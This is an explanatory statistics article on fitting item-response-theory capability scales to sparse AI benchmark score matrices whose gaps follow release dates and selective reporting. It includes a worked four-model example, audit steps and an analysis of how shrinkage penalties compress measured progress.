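# Calibrating AI capability scales when benchmark scores are not missing at random

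## The score matrix and why its gaps follow a pattern

An AI capability scale gives each AI model a single number, called its ability, calculated from its scores on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. The scores form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Each cell represents one model-benchmark pair and is observed if the pair has a score and missing if not.

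Most cells in the score matrix are empty. If the models in the rows and the benchmarks in the columns are sorted by release date, from oldest to newest, the observed scores tend to lie along the diagonal. Old models mostly have scores on old benchmarks and new models on new ones, which leaves the other two corners largely empty. Anyone fitting a scale to this matrix therefore has to compare old and new models that were rarely tested on the same benchmarks.

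### Why put benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can only compare models within a narrow range of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense language test from 2019. Tracking progress from GPT-2 to o3 therefore requires several benchmarks and a way to convert between their scores.

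Examiners solved a version of this problem decades ago, for students who had sat different exams. Their method, item response theory, treats each answer as the outcome of a contest between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) traces the basic logistic model to Rasch in 1960 and the addition of a slope to Lord in 1980, and puts AI models in the place of students and benchmark questions in the place of exam questions. Ho and colleagues apply much the same formula to whole benchmarks, because many benchmarks come without question-by-question results:

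expected score = σ(slope × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the expected score rises with ability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the formula gives σ(0), or 50%, so a benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model's expected score is 50%.

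Epoch AI's *Methodology* documents an index that the research group keeps up to date with this formula, and it supplies the parameter values for this example. The index fixes GPT-5's ability at 150. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, so GPT-5's expected score is σ(0.08 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.368), or 59%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, which makes GPT-5's expected score 72%. A model needs about 35 extra points of ability to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

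The arithmetic is easier in logits. The logit of a score is the natural log of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%, so 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1 and 27% is about −1. Taking logits undoes σ, which leaves logit = slope × (C − D).

Calibration estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores. Scores alone cannot fix the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They then estimated the remaining values for 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible cells. On the resulting scale, the best models gained roughly 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This trend spans the whole staircase, so it matters how the staircase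 came about.

### How the staircase arises

People build benchmarks that the best models of the day mostly fail, because a test those models already pass provides little information. Epoch AI says it added a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to its own evaluations because the older MATH Level 5 was reaching saturation, and it added FrontierMath as well. Developers also move to the new tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced models in 2025, and found that 71.9% had come out in the previous three years.

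Meanwhile, older benchmarks stop receiving new scores as they saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models score close to the best result so far and differ by no more than noise. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. The paper advises benchmark developers to plan from the start for when a benchmark will be retired.

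A benchmark's column can also stop filling for other reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked solutions as the main reasons for stopping. OpenAI's later models will have blank entries in the Verified column unless someone outside the company tests them.

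Sometimes no new benchmark replaces a saturated one. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated by early 2026, and the company based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Survey answers have no obvious place in a score matrix, so a scale of autonomy would lack data at the top, where people most want to read it.

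Rows can also close to new scores, usually permanently, because outsiders can no longer run a model once its company withdraws it. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) set out to collect more than a million scores of 18 frontier models on individual questions, but 4.29% of them were missing, partly because some model versions had become unavailable. The missing share would probably be larger in a project that included older models. Some models never become available to outsiders at all. Epoch AI has no results of its own for Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher because their makers only used them in-house.

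Developers also choose which scores to show. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each reported by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Even AIME 2025, the most common, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. These figures probably overstate the gaps, since the count excludes model cards and technical papers, which may report more scores. But developers have the most reason to be selective in announcements.

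Developers can be selective about which scores they publish without exaggerating them. When Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with its own runs, most agreed closely. Among the exceptions was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI measured 55%, a gap Epoch AI attributes to test settings. Mistral had not reported a score for Mistral Large, so there was nothing to compare. This evidence covers only one benchmark, but it suggests that the scores developers publish are mostly sound and that the ones they leave out are the bigger worry.

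Independent evaluators could fill the gaps, but their money is limited and their readers want to know about the latest model. Epoch AI says it puts leading releases first because its top priority is the state of the art. The resulting gaps make benchmarks hard to compare. For a study of how benchmarks correlate, Epoch AI required every pair of benchmarks to have at least five models in common, which left only 15 benchmarks.

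The staircase is only a tendency, because cost works slightly against it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on evaluation data, notes that expensive models get fewer evaluations, and some of the newest models are expensive.

### Three classes of missing score

How a missing score affects a scale depends on why the score is missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now sort these processes into three classes, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits to Rubin's paper.

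Scores are **missing completely at random** when the chance that a score is missing does not depend on any score, observed or missing. For example, a disk fault might erase ten random results from an evaluator's GPQA runs on fifty models. Such losses do happen, but they cannot produce a staircase pattern of gaps.

Scores are **missing at random** if, given the observed data, whether a score is missing does not depend on the unobserved scores. Suppose an evaluator runs FrontierMath only on models that scored above 50% on MATH Level 5, and publishes all the results. The missing FrontierMath scores are not random in the everyday sense, because they all belong to weaker models. But they are missing at random in the technical sense, because whether they are missing depends only on the MATH Level 5 scores, which are in the table.

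Scores are **missing not at random** if whether a cell in the matrix is filled depends on unseen scores, even after accounting for the observed ones. For example, a developer might run its new model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, and leave the result out of its announcement because the score is disappointing. A rival whose model has the same scores on every other benchmark does better on the exam and publishes the result. Since the models' other scores match, the first model's cell is empty because of the score its developer withheld.

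The names cause a lot of confusion. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, complain that statisticians have used "missing at random" inconsistently. The confusion also appears in AI evaluation. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark that grows over time, so older models faced 713 or 880 of its problems and newer ones all 1,055. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that the missing scores are not missing at random, because newer models tend to be more capable. That seems too quick. If the evaluation date alone decided which problems a model faced, and the analyst counts that date among the observed data, then whether a score is missing does not depend on the unseen scores once the date is known, and the scores are missing at random.

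The same chapter lists models that nobody runs on a benchmark because they would probably do badly. Their scores are missing at random if evaluators based that expectation on published scores, but not if they based it on a private trial run.

### Four models and three benchmarks

A small example lets us check all this by hand. Models A and B form an older cohort, meaning a group released in the same period, with abilities 0 and 1. Models C and D form a newer cohort with abilities 2 and 3. (C and D are model names here; the formula's C and D are written out as "ability" and "difficulty".) The benchmarks Old, Link and New have difficulties 0, 1.5 and 3. Every slope is 1, so a score in logits is ability minus difficulty. The older cohort took Old and Link, and the newer cohort took Link and New. Link is called a link benchmark because both cohorts took it, which allows a comparison between them.

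| Score in logits | Old | Link | New | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | −1.5 | missing | −0.75 |
| Model B | 1 | −0.5 | missing | 0.25 |
| Model C | missing | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Model D | missing | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Column average | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | |

The column averages make New look 1 logit harder than Old, but the true difference is 3 logits. The averages understate it because the models that took New are, on average, 2 logits more able than the models that took Old.

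Row averages fail in the same way. The older cohort averages −0.25 and the newer one 0.25, a gap of 0.5 instead of the true 2, because the newer models took tests that were 1.5 logits harder on average. The averages also rank model B above model C, even though C's ability is one logit higher. A leaderboard that averaged percentages would show B at 55% and C at 45%.

Now fit abilities and difficulties together. The usual recipe looks for the values that bring predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones, and it skips the empty cells. The loss function that Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, minimise is likewise a sum over observed entries only. In the example one can find the answer by substitution:

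1. Set Old's difficulty to 0 to fix the zero point. The scores on Old then give A an ability of 0 and B an ability of 1.
2. A scored −1.5 on Link, so Link's difficulty is 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. B's score gives 1 + 0.5, the same.
3. C and D scored 0.5 and 1.5 on Link, so their abilities are 2 and 3.
4. C scored −1 on New, which puts New's difficulty at 2 + 1 = 3. D's score agrees.

Every value matches the truth, and the fit is exact. It also correctly predicts the four missing scores, which are −3 and −2 for the older models on New and 2 and 3 for the newer models on Old.

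With noiseless scores and the right formula, the recovery does not depend on why the cells are empty. An evaluator could have run Link first, then given New to the models that scored above 50% and Old to the rest, which would make the gaps missing at random. Or the developers could have run everything and published only scores between 15% and 85%, which would make them missing not at random. Both rules leave exactly the table above, so nobody could tell from the table which rule produced it.

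Because real scores are noisy, the choice of which ones to publish can matter a great deal. Suppose the developers of C and D each ran Link several times and published only their highest score, which was 0.3 logits too high in both cases. Every other score is exact. The joint fit then puts C at 2.3, D at 3.3 and New at 3.3, and it overstates the gap between the cohorts by 0.3. All eight predictions still match the published scores exactly, so checking the fit against those scores would not reveal the error.

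## Auditing the gaps before fitting anything

A good fit is no evidence that the missing scores are harmless, so analysts have to examine them separately. It makes sense to do this before fitting, because the results may limit which models and benchmarks the scale can cover.

### Step 1: Count the cells

The fill rate is the number of observed scores divided by the number of cells. The four-model example has 8 scores in 12 cells, or 67%. Real matrices are much emptier. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft (2026) searched release posts, technical reports, model cards and leaderboards for scores of frontier models, adding every rival model they came across until they found no new ones. They filled 7.6% of the cells. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh et al., 2026) reports a fill rate of 15% for Every Eval Ever,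 a community-run store of evaluation results.

| Matrix | Models | Columns | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, May 2026, unfiltered | 188 | 316 benchmarks | 7.6% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, August 2026, unfiltered | 283 | 712 benchmarks | 4.3% |
| Every Eval Ever, from Helm and colleagues | 165 | 36 benchmarks | 15% |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 benchmarks | 19.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, from Stanford AIMS Lab | 72 | 1,055 questions | 88.8% |

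LiveCodeBench is so much fuller because it is a single benchmark with questions as columns.

A low fill rate is not bad in itself. Between May and August, Zeng and Papailiopoulos nearly doubled the number of scores in their data, but the fill rate fell because the number of benchmarks more than doubled. A new benchmark with one score lowers the fill rate without harming any estimate.

The rate also depends on what counts as a row. A model listed at three levels of reasoning effort can look like three models that share many benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged such variants, which left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 of the original 4,493 scores. The description of the released data, Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, gives 4,903 raw scores instead of 4,493, so it is safer to count from the data files than to copy a published total.

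### Step 2: Sort by release date

The next step is to sort the rows and columns by release date and shade the observed cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead sort their matrix by coverage, with the fullest rows and columns first. Almost any sparse matrix sorted that way has a full corner and an empty one, so the plot cannot reveal a staircase.

The places to check in the sorted matrix are where the band of observed cells gets thin. In Ho and colleagues' data, this happens before 2023, where there are only a handful of models and about 100 scores. Any comparison that reaches back to 2019 depends on those scores.

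### Step 3: Count the shared models

For each pair of benchmarks, we can count the models with scores on both. If R has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, with 1 for an observed score and 0 for a missing one, then RᵀR contains all these counts. In the example, Link shares two models with Old and two with New, but Old and New share none. Ho and colleagues publish a chart of such counts with the benchmarks in date order, so pairs from distant years are far from the diagonal.

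Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two benchmarks often had only 5 to 12 models in common, even after they removed the sparsest rows and columns. They also found blocks with no missing scores. One block of four benchmarks had 42 models, one of seven had 11, and one of thirteen had 6. RRᵀ gives the number of benchmarks each pair of models shares. In Every Eval Ever, Helm and colleagues found that 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

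For each pair of benchmarks, the audit should list the release dates of the shared models as well as their number. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Five shared models that run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 would therefore make two benchmarks look closely related even if they ranked every model in between differently.

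It is also worth checking that the shared models answered the same questions. They did on 26 of the 33 tasks that Helm and colleagues examined in Every Eval Ever. The other seven were arena-style tasks, which compare models' answers head to head, and their average overlap in questions was between 27% and 66%.

### Step 4: Check that everything connects

The observed scores can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each model and each benchmark, and a line for each score joining that model to that benchmark. The graph is connected if every dot can be reached from every other dot along the lines. Standard graph software checks this almost instantly.

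If the graph splits into two disconnected pieces, the scores contain no information about how far apart the pieces are on the capability scale. Without Link, the example would split into A, B and Old on one side and C, D and New on the other. Adding 5 to the abilities of C and D and to the difficulty of New would then leave the prediction for every observed score unchanged.

The fitting software may not warn you about this. Ho and colleagues, for instance, add a small penalty on large parameter values to their fit. With this kind of penalty, the software returns an ability for every model even when the graph is in pieces, and the distance between the pieces comes entirely from the penalty.

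A connected graph can still depend on a single cell, model or benchmark to stay connected. Removing each one in turn and repeating the check reveals these weak points. In the example, the graph survives the loss of any one cell, but not the loss of the Link column. Graph software can also find the smallest set of cells whose removal would separate the oldest models from the newest. Those cells are worth checking by hand against the original source, because an error in one of them can shift the capability estimates for a whole cohort.

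When the fit also estimates slopes, a connected graph is necessary but not enough. Suppose model B had never taken Link. Model A would still connect the graph, but the fit would have to estimate both Link's slope and its difficulty from A's score of −1.5. A slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1.5 would fit, but so would a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 3. The second solution would put model C at 4 and model D at 6 instead of at 2 and 3, and would give New a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 6. Both solutions match all seven remaining scores exactly. A single benchmark that joins two cohorts therefore needs scores from at least two models of different ability in each.

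### What filtering removes

Most people who build a scale drop the sparsest rows and columns before fitting. Ho and colleagues removed models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, and Epoch AI requires at least four for its index. Zeng and Papailiopoulos set a minimum for benchmarks too. Each removal lowers other counts, so they repeated the filter until nothing more dropped out. They compared several thresholds and used 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark:

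| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models × benchmarks left | Scores left | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 188 × 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 8 | 130 × 141 | 3,201 | 17.5% |
| 10 | 12 | 124 × 104 | 2,795 | 21.7% |
| 10 | 16 | 112 × 70 | 2,246 | 28.6% |
| **15** | **8** | **84 × 133** | **2,604** | **23.3%** |
| 15 | 12 | 61 × 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% |
| 15 | 16 | 53 × 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% |
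| 20 | 8 | 49 × 110 | 1,885 | 35.0% |
| 20 | 12 | 41 × 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |
| 20 | 16 | nothing | 0 | – |

The four-model example shows how the collapse in the last row, which may look like a mistake, can happen. If we require at least two scores per model and three per benchmark, we drop Old and New because they have only two scores each. Every model is then left with only its Link score, so we drop all the models too.

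Filtering by coverage is itself a selection, and it tends to remove the newest benchmarks and the oldest models. The newest benchmarks have few scores because they are new, and the oldest models have few because most benchmarks came after them. Benchmarks that only one developer uses may also be removed. Microsoft marks which benchmarks remained after filtering. The filter removed at least 15 that Microsoft sources to the model card of ByteDance's Seed 2.0. It also removed all three that Microsoft classes as cybersecurity, including the widely used Cybench, although it kept CyberGym, which is listed under another heading. Someone who wanted a scale to track dangerous capabilities might not expect a coverage filter to remove cybersecurity benchmarks.

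Filtering can also make a method look better than it is. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.92 percentage points without a coverage filter and 3.83 with coverage minimums of 15 and 16. But the second figure covers only the scores left after filtering, which exclude the sparse cells where prediction is hardest.

Excluding data by date can change a headline result. Ho and colleagues report a trend of 0.55 units a year, which leaves out data from before 2023. With those data included, the trend is 0.42. The cut may still be reasonable, because progress may have been slower in the early years, as their own search for a change in the trend suggests. But a reader who saw only one figure would not know how much the result depended on about 100 scores.

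It helps to keep a list of everything the filter removed, with release dates and developers, and to fit the scale at more than one threshold. The filter may also have removed a link, so the connection check has to be repeated after filtering.

### Step 5: Record why each cell is empty

Public datasets rarely have a place for this information. Microsoft's files, for example, have one row per observed score, with its source and test settings, and no rows for missing scores. The auditor needs a second table, with one row per gap and a reason for each:

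| Reason | How to recognise it | What the gap depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | Model and benchmark came out far apart, or one is very recent | Release dates |
| Model out of reach | The developer withdrew the model or never released it | Access, often related to age |
| Cannot be run | The model is closed and the benchmark needs a local copy | Type of access |
| Cost | The model or the benchmark is expensive to run | Price |
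| Assumed zero | Evaluators expected the model to fail | Published scores, or a private trial |
| Result withheld | Someone ran the test and kept the score back | The missing score itself |

Stanford AIMS Lab points out the third reason, which is easy to overlook because it affects only some benchmarks. An auditor can look up dates, prices and access, and a statistical model can then account for them. For an assumed zero, it is better to leave the cell empty and record the reason than to enter a 0, because nobody measured that score and 0% has no finite logit.

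Many gaps will have the reason "unknown", and researching them all would take months. The ones to start with are gaps among the newest models and gaps near the weak links from step 4.

Observed cells need a similar check when they have more than one score. Ho and colleagues took the highest score when a model had results under different settings, the same practice that inflated the newer cohort in the four-model example. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the developer's release post to every other source. For GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, they use the 100% from OpenAI's post and store the 99% from a model card as an alternative. The one-point difference hardly matters, but storing the alternatives lets later users refit the scale with the lower scores.

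### What tests of the gaps can show

Two kinds of test can detect a pattern in the gaps. The first is Roderick Little's 1988 test, which groups rows with the same gaps and checks whether the groups' average scores differ from the overall averages by more than chance would explain. In the example, the older cohort averages −1 logit on Link and the newer one averages 1. With more models per cohort, a difference like that would lead the test to reject the hypothesis that the scores are missing completely at random.

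That result is expected on a staircase. The test is also hard to run on a wide matrix because it requires estimates of how all the columns vary together. Even the filtered matrix of Zeng and Papailiopoulos has too few rows, with 84 for 133 columns. The test is more practical on a handful of well-covered benchmarks.

A regression is more informative. It treats every cell as a data point and models the chance that the cell is observed:

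log-odds of being observed = a + b × (years between the model's release and the benchmark's) + c × (distance of the predicted score from 50%, in logits)

The predicted scores come from a provisional calibration. Each prediction should leave out the cell's own score, because otherwise observed cells would have an advantage over missing ones. A negative b means that cells far from the diagonal are more often empty, and its size measures how steep the staircase is. A negative c means that, among cells with the same age gap, people tend to run or publish tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

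The two effects can be impossible to separate. In the example, the observed scores all lie within 1.5 logits of 50%, and the missing ones would all be at least 2 logits away. The missing cells are also the only ones that pair an old model with New or a new model with Old. Either effect explains every gap, so the regression can't estimate their separate contributions. In real matrices the two overlap less completely, and the cells that help separate them are those where age and expected score give different predictions about whether a score is missing, such as a weak new model on an old benchmark.

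Even a clear result from the regression cannot settle the most important question, which is whether scores are missing at random. The predictions come from observed scores, so a large c is compatible with scores that are missing at random. A c of zero does not rule out that developers withhold scores that fall below their predictions, because the regression cannot measure that shortfall when the score is missing.

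Suppose 100 models have identical scores on every other benchmark, and 60 of them have published scores on a new exam, averaging 40%. If the other 40 would also average 40%, the gaps could be missing at random. If they would average 25%, because their developers held back bad results, the true average for all 100 is 34%. The published table is the same in both cases, so no test of that table can distinguish them.

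Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2008, in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart with equal fit*. A model of incomplete data has two parts. One describes which cells are observed and what scores they contain, and the other describes the missing scores given that information. The data can only test the first part. Given any model in which scores are missing not at random, one can keep the first part and replace the second with one that makes the scores missing at random. The new model fits the data exactly as well. Choosing between them requires information from outside the matrix, such as knowledge of how developers choose what to publish, or new runs of some of the missing tests.

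### Evidence on selective reporting

Epoch AI accepts that developers may publish only the scores that flatter their models. To reduce this bias, it runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. This seems sound where such sources exist, though someone still chooses which models to test. But Epoch AI's own runs covered only five of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, and it took the scores on a set of older benchmarks from developers' model cards and technical reports. The protection is therefore probably weakest at the old end of the scale.

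It can be hard to find out how many scores come from developers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say in one place that roughly half of their scores come from outside the model's own developer, and in another that about four in five come from the developer's own materials. Both can't be right if they describe the same scores. Perhaps developers often publish scores for rival models, and the two counts treat these differently. That distinction matters because developers have reason to flatter their own models but not their rivals'. Microsoft labels every score in the released data with its source type and a link, but its description of the data gives no totals. Neither figure is safe to use until someone counts the rows.

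Ho and colleagues looked directly for selective reporting. They counted a benchmark as reported if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. They then estimated the models' abilities separately from nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

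To see whether chance could explain the difference, they split the benchmarks at random many times and repeated the comparison. They did this with each benchmark in turn as the fixed point of the scale, and the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, averaging 0.22. So they found no statistically significant sign that developers train for the benchmarks they report or choose which scores to publish.

With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect. If the random differences are roughly normally distributed, a difference of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of between 0.10 and 0.16 units, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided. The result would then be compatible with anything from no difference to a true difference of 0.3 units, which is more than six months of progress. It is evidence against a difference of half a unit or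 more.

The test also can't detect selective reporting within a single benchmark, such as a developer publishing GPQA scores for its strong models and withholding them for its weak ones, because it compares benchmarks with each other. Nor would it detect inflation that was the same for every model. If all models gained half a logit on a benchmark, the fit would give that benchmark a lower difficulty and leave the abilities unchanged, so comparisons between models would not be affected. Uneven inflation would distort those comparisons, for example if newer models gained more than older ones, and the test can detect it only if it is large.

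## When a fit may ignore the missing scores

An audit can explain many of the gaps in a score matrix, but it cannot show whether the scores are missing at random. Calibration can often proceed without knowing this, depending on why the scores are missing and how the fit treats the models' abilities. Estimating every ability as a free parameter is safer than pulling them all towards a common average, but neither approach protects against developers who withhold low scores.

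Psychometricians worked out most of this for exams. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) applies Rubin's theory to several reasons students answer different questions, all of which have counterparts in AI evaluation. In targeted testing, examiners choose questions based on something they already know about the student, such as the school year, just as an evaluator might run new benchmarks on new models. In adaptive testing, earlier answers determine later questions, much as a good score on MATH Level 5 might lead an evaluator to run a model on FrontierMath. A developer who leaves out a bad result is like a student who reads a question and skips it.

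### What an ordinary fit leaves out

The likelihood is the probability of the data for given parameter values, and a fit looks for the values that make it as high as possible. The data here are the scores we can see and the pattern of gaps, R. If C and D stand for all the abilities and difficulties, the likelihood is

p(seen, R) = ∫ p(seen, unseen | C, D) × p(R | seen, unseen) d(unseen)

The first factor, the response model, gives the probability of each set of scores. The second, the reporting rule, gives the probability of this pattern of missing scores. The missing scores are unknown, so the integral sums over their possible values.

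If the reporting rule does not involve the unseen scores, it can move outside the integral, which leaves

p(seen, R) = p(R | seen) × p(seen | C, D)

An ordinary calibration maximises only the second factor. This loses nothing, because the first factor contains neither C nor D. *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs* (Eggen and Verhelst, 2011) gives Rubin's two conditions for ignoring the first factor. The scores must be missing at random, and the parameters of the reporting rule must be unconnected to those of the response model. Gaps that meet both conditions are called ignorable. Eggen and Verhelst add that the conditions guarantee only the correct likelihood, so an estimate from a handful of scores can still be poor.

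### When every ability is free

If evaluators choose which tests to run by release date alone, both conditions hold, and the missing scores cause no bias, even if test coverage changes sharply with release date.

Now suppose evaluators can judge a model's ability well, and they skip any benchmark that is far too easy or too hard for it. The likelihood becomes

p(seen, R) = p(R | C, D) × p(seen | C, D)

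The first factor now contains C and D, so the second of Rubin's conditions fails. A fit that drops this factor loses information, since the existence of a FrontierMath score is evidence that a model is strong. But dropping it doesn't introduce selection bias, because the evaluators' choice depends on the model's expected score, not on whether its actual score happens to be higher or lower. The errors in the observed scores therefore behave as they would in a full table. Stanford AIMS Lab is right that the pattern of gaps carries information, but a fit with free abilities can still ignore it.

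All this assumes that the response model is right. Ho and colleagues point out that guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice benchmark with four options. If a model's ability is 3 units below the difficulty and the slope is 1, it should answer 4.7% of the questions correctly without guessing, and guessing on the rest brings its score to about 29%. That score is −0.9 logits, so a formula without a guessing floor puts the model 0.9 units below the difficulty instead of 3. In a full table this error would affect every model that guesses, but if only the older cohort took multiple-choice tests, it would distort the gap between cohorts.

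Free abilities also have a statistical drawback. Eggen and Verhelst note that estimating a separate ability for every student, alongside the difficulties, does not give consistent estimates. Adding more students never quite removes the error in the difficulties, because each student adds another unknown ability and only a few answers. The error also occurs in complete tables, so it isn't a selection bias. It is one reason psychometricians often prefer marginal maximum likelihood, which treats the abilities as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its mean and spread.

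### One prior for every model

If a fit treats abilities as random draws, they count as unseen data. Release date influences which benchmarks a model is tested on and is also related to ability. If the fit includes release dates, which scores are missing depends only on observed data, and the fit can ignore the reason they are missing. If it leaves the dates out, which scores are missing depends on the unseen abilities, even given the observed scores, and the fit can't safely ignore the reason. Whether the missing scores are ignorable therefore depends on the fit as well as on how the scores were reported.

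Eggen and Verhelst show how large the damage can be. They simulated 1,000 weaker students with a mean ability of −1 and 1,000 stronger ones with a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The weaker students answered questions 1 to 6 and the stronger ones questions 4 to 9, so three questions linked the groups. They then estimated the difficulties twice, once with a single ability distribution for everyone and once with one for each group:

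| Question | Answered by | True difficulty | One distribution | Two distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weaker | −2.0 | −1.52 | −1.98 |
| 2 | weaker | −1.0 | −0.42 | −0.94 |
| 3 | weaker | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| 4–6 | both | 0 | −0.05 to 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| 7 | stronger | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 8 | stronger | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 9 | stronger | 2.0 | 1.48 | 2.00 |

With a single distribution, questions 3 and 7 were estimated to be equally hard, although their true difficulties differ by a full unit. The standard errors for these questions were about 0.07, so chance cannot explain errors of half a unit. Fitting two distributions removed the bias. In *Incomplete data and item parameter estimates under JMLE and MML*, DeMars (2002) simulated a similar design and found that a single distribution also made the easier test look too hard and the harder test look too easy. DeMars also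 notes that joint maximum likelihood, which treats each ability as a free parameter, easily handles such missing data.

### Shrinkage in the four-model example

The penalty that Ho and colleagues put on large parameter values acts as a prior. Minimising squared errors plus a squared penalty gives the same estimates as assuming normal noise and a normal prior centred on zero.

To see the effect in the four-model example, subtract 1.5 from every ability and difficulty so that both are centred on zero. The abilities of A to D become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the difficulties of Old, Link and New become −1.5, 0 and 1.5. With a penalty of strength λ, the fit minimises

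sum over observed cells of (score − ability + difficulty)² + λ × (sum of squared abilities + sum of squared difficulties)

Setting the derivative for one ability to zero gives

ability = sum of (score + difficulty) over the model's benchmarks ÷ (number of benchmarks + λ)

Without λ, this is a plain average. With λ = 1, the estimate is the same as if the model had taken one more test that showed its ability to be exactly average. The difficulties shrink in the same way, and the two effects reinforce each other. A lower difficulty for New reduces the estimated abilities of C and D, which reduces the difficulty of New further.

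The equations can be solved by hand because the example is symmetric. The gap between the cohorts' mean abilities is (4 + λ) / ((2 + λ)² − 2), and the gap between A and B is 2 / (2 + λ).

| | True value | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between cohorts | 2 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Gap between A and B | 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Gap in difficulty, Old to New | 3 | 2.57 | 1.14 |
| Gap between cohorts if no score were missing | 2 | 1.94 | 1.50 |

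Even the weaker penalty removes 15% of the gap between cohorts, but only 5% of the gap between two models in the same cohort. It therefore reduces progress over time relative to the differences between models of the same period, whereas shrinking everything equally would only change the unit of the scale. The last row shows that the missing cells cause most of this reduction, since in a full table the weaker penalty would remove only 3% of the gap between cohorts.

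The harm from a penalty of λ = 0.1 is easy to miss. The penalty corresponds to a prior variance ten times the noise variance. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the prior's would be 1.58, which is wider than the actual spread of the four abilities. The fit also stays within about 3 percentage points of all eight published scores.

The remedy is to estimate a separate mean for each cohort and penalise only each model's distance from its cohort's mean. If the difficulties are also free, the gap between cohorts returns to exactly 2 and the gap between Old and New to exactly 3, however strong the penalty is. The gap between A and B still shrinks, which may be acceptable in exchange for steadier estimates.

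Freeing the cohort means is not enough if the fit still pulls the difficulties towards a common centre. The gap between cohorts is then 1.86 with λ = 0.1 and only 1.25 with λ = 1. One could also replace the cohort means with a straight line in release date, but that would pull the estimates towards steady progress, which is bad for a scale meant to detect acceleration. Once the means are free, the gap between cohorts depends entirely on the link benchmarks, including any errors in their scores.

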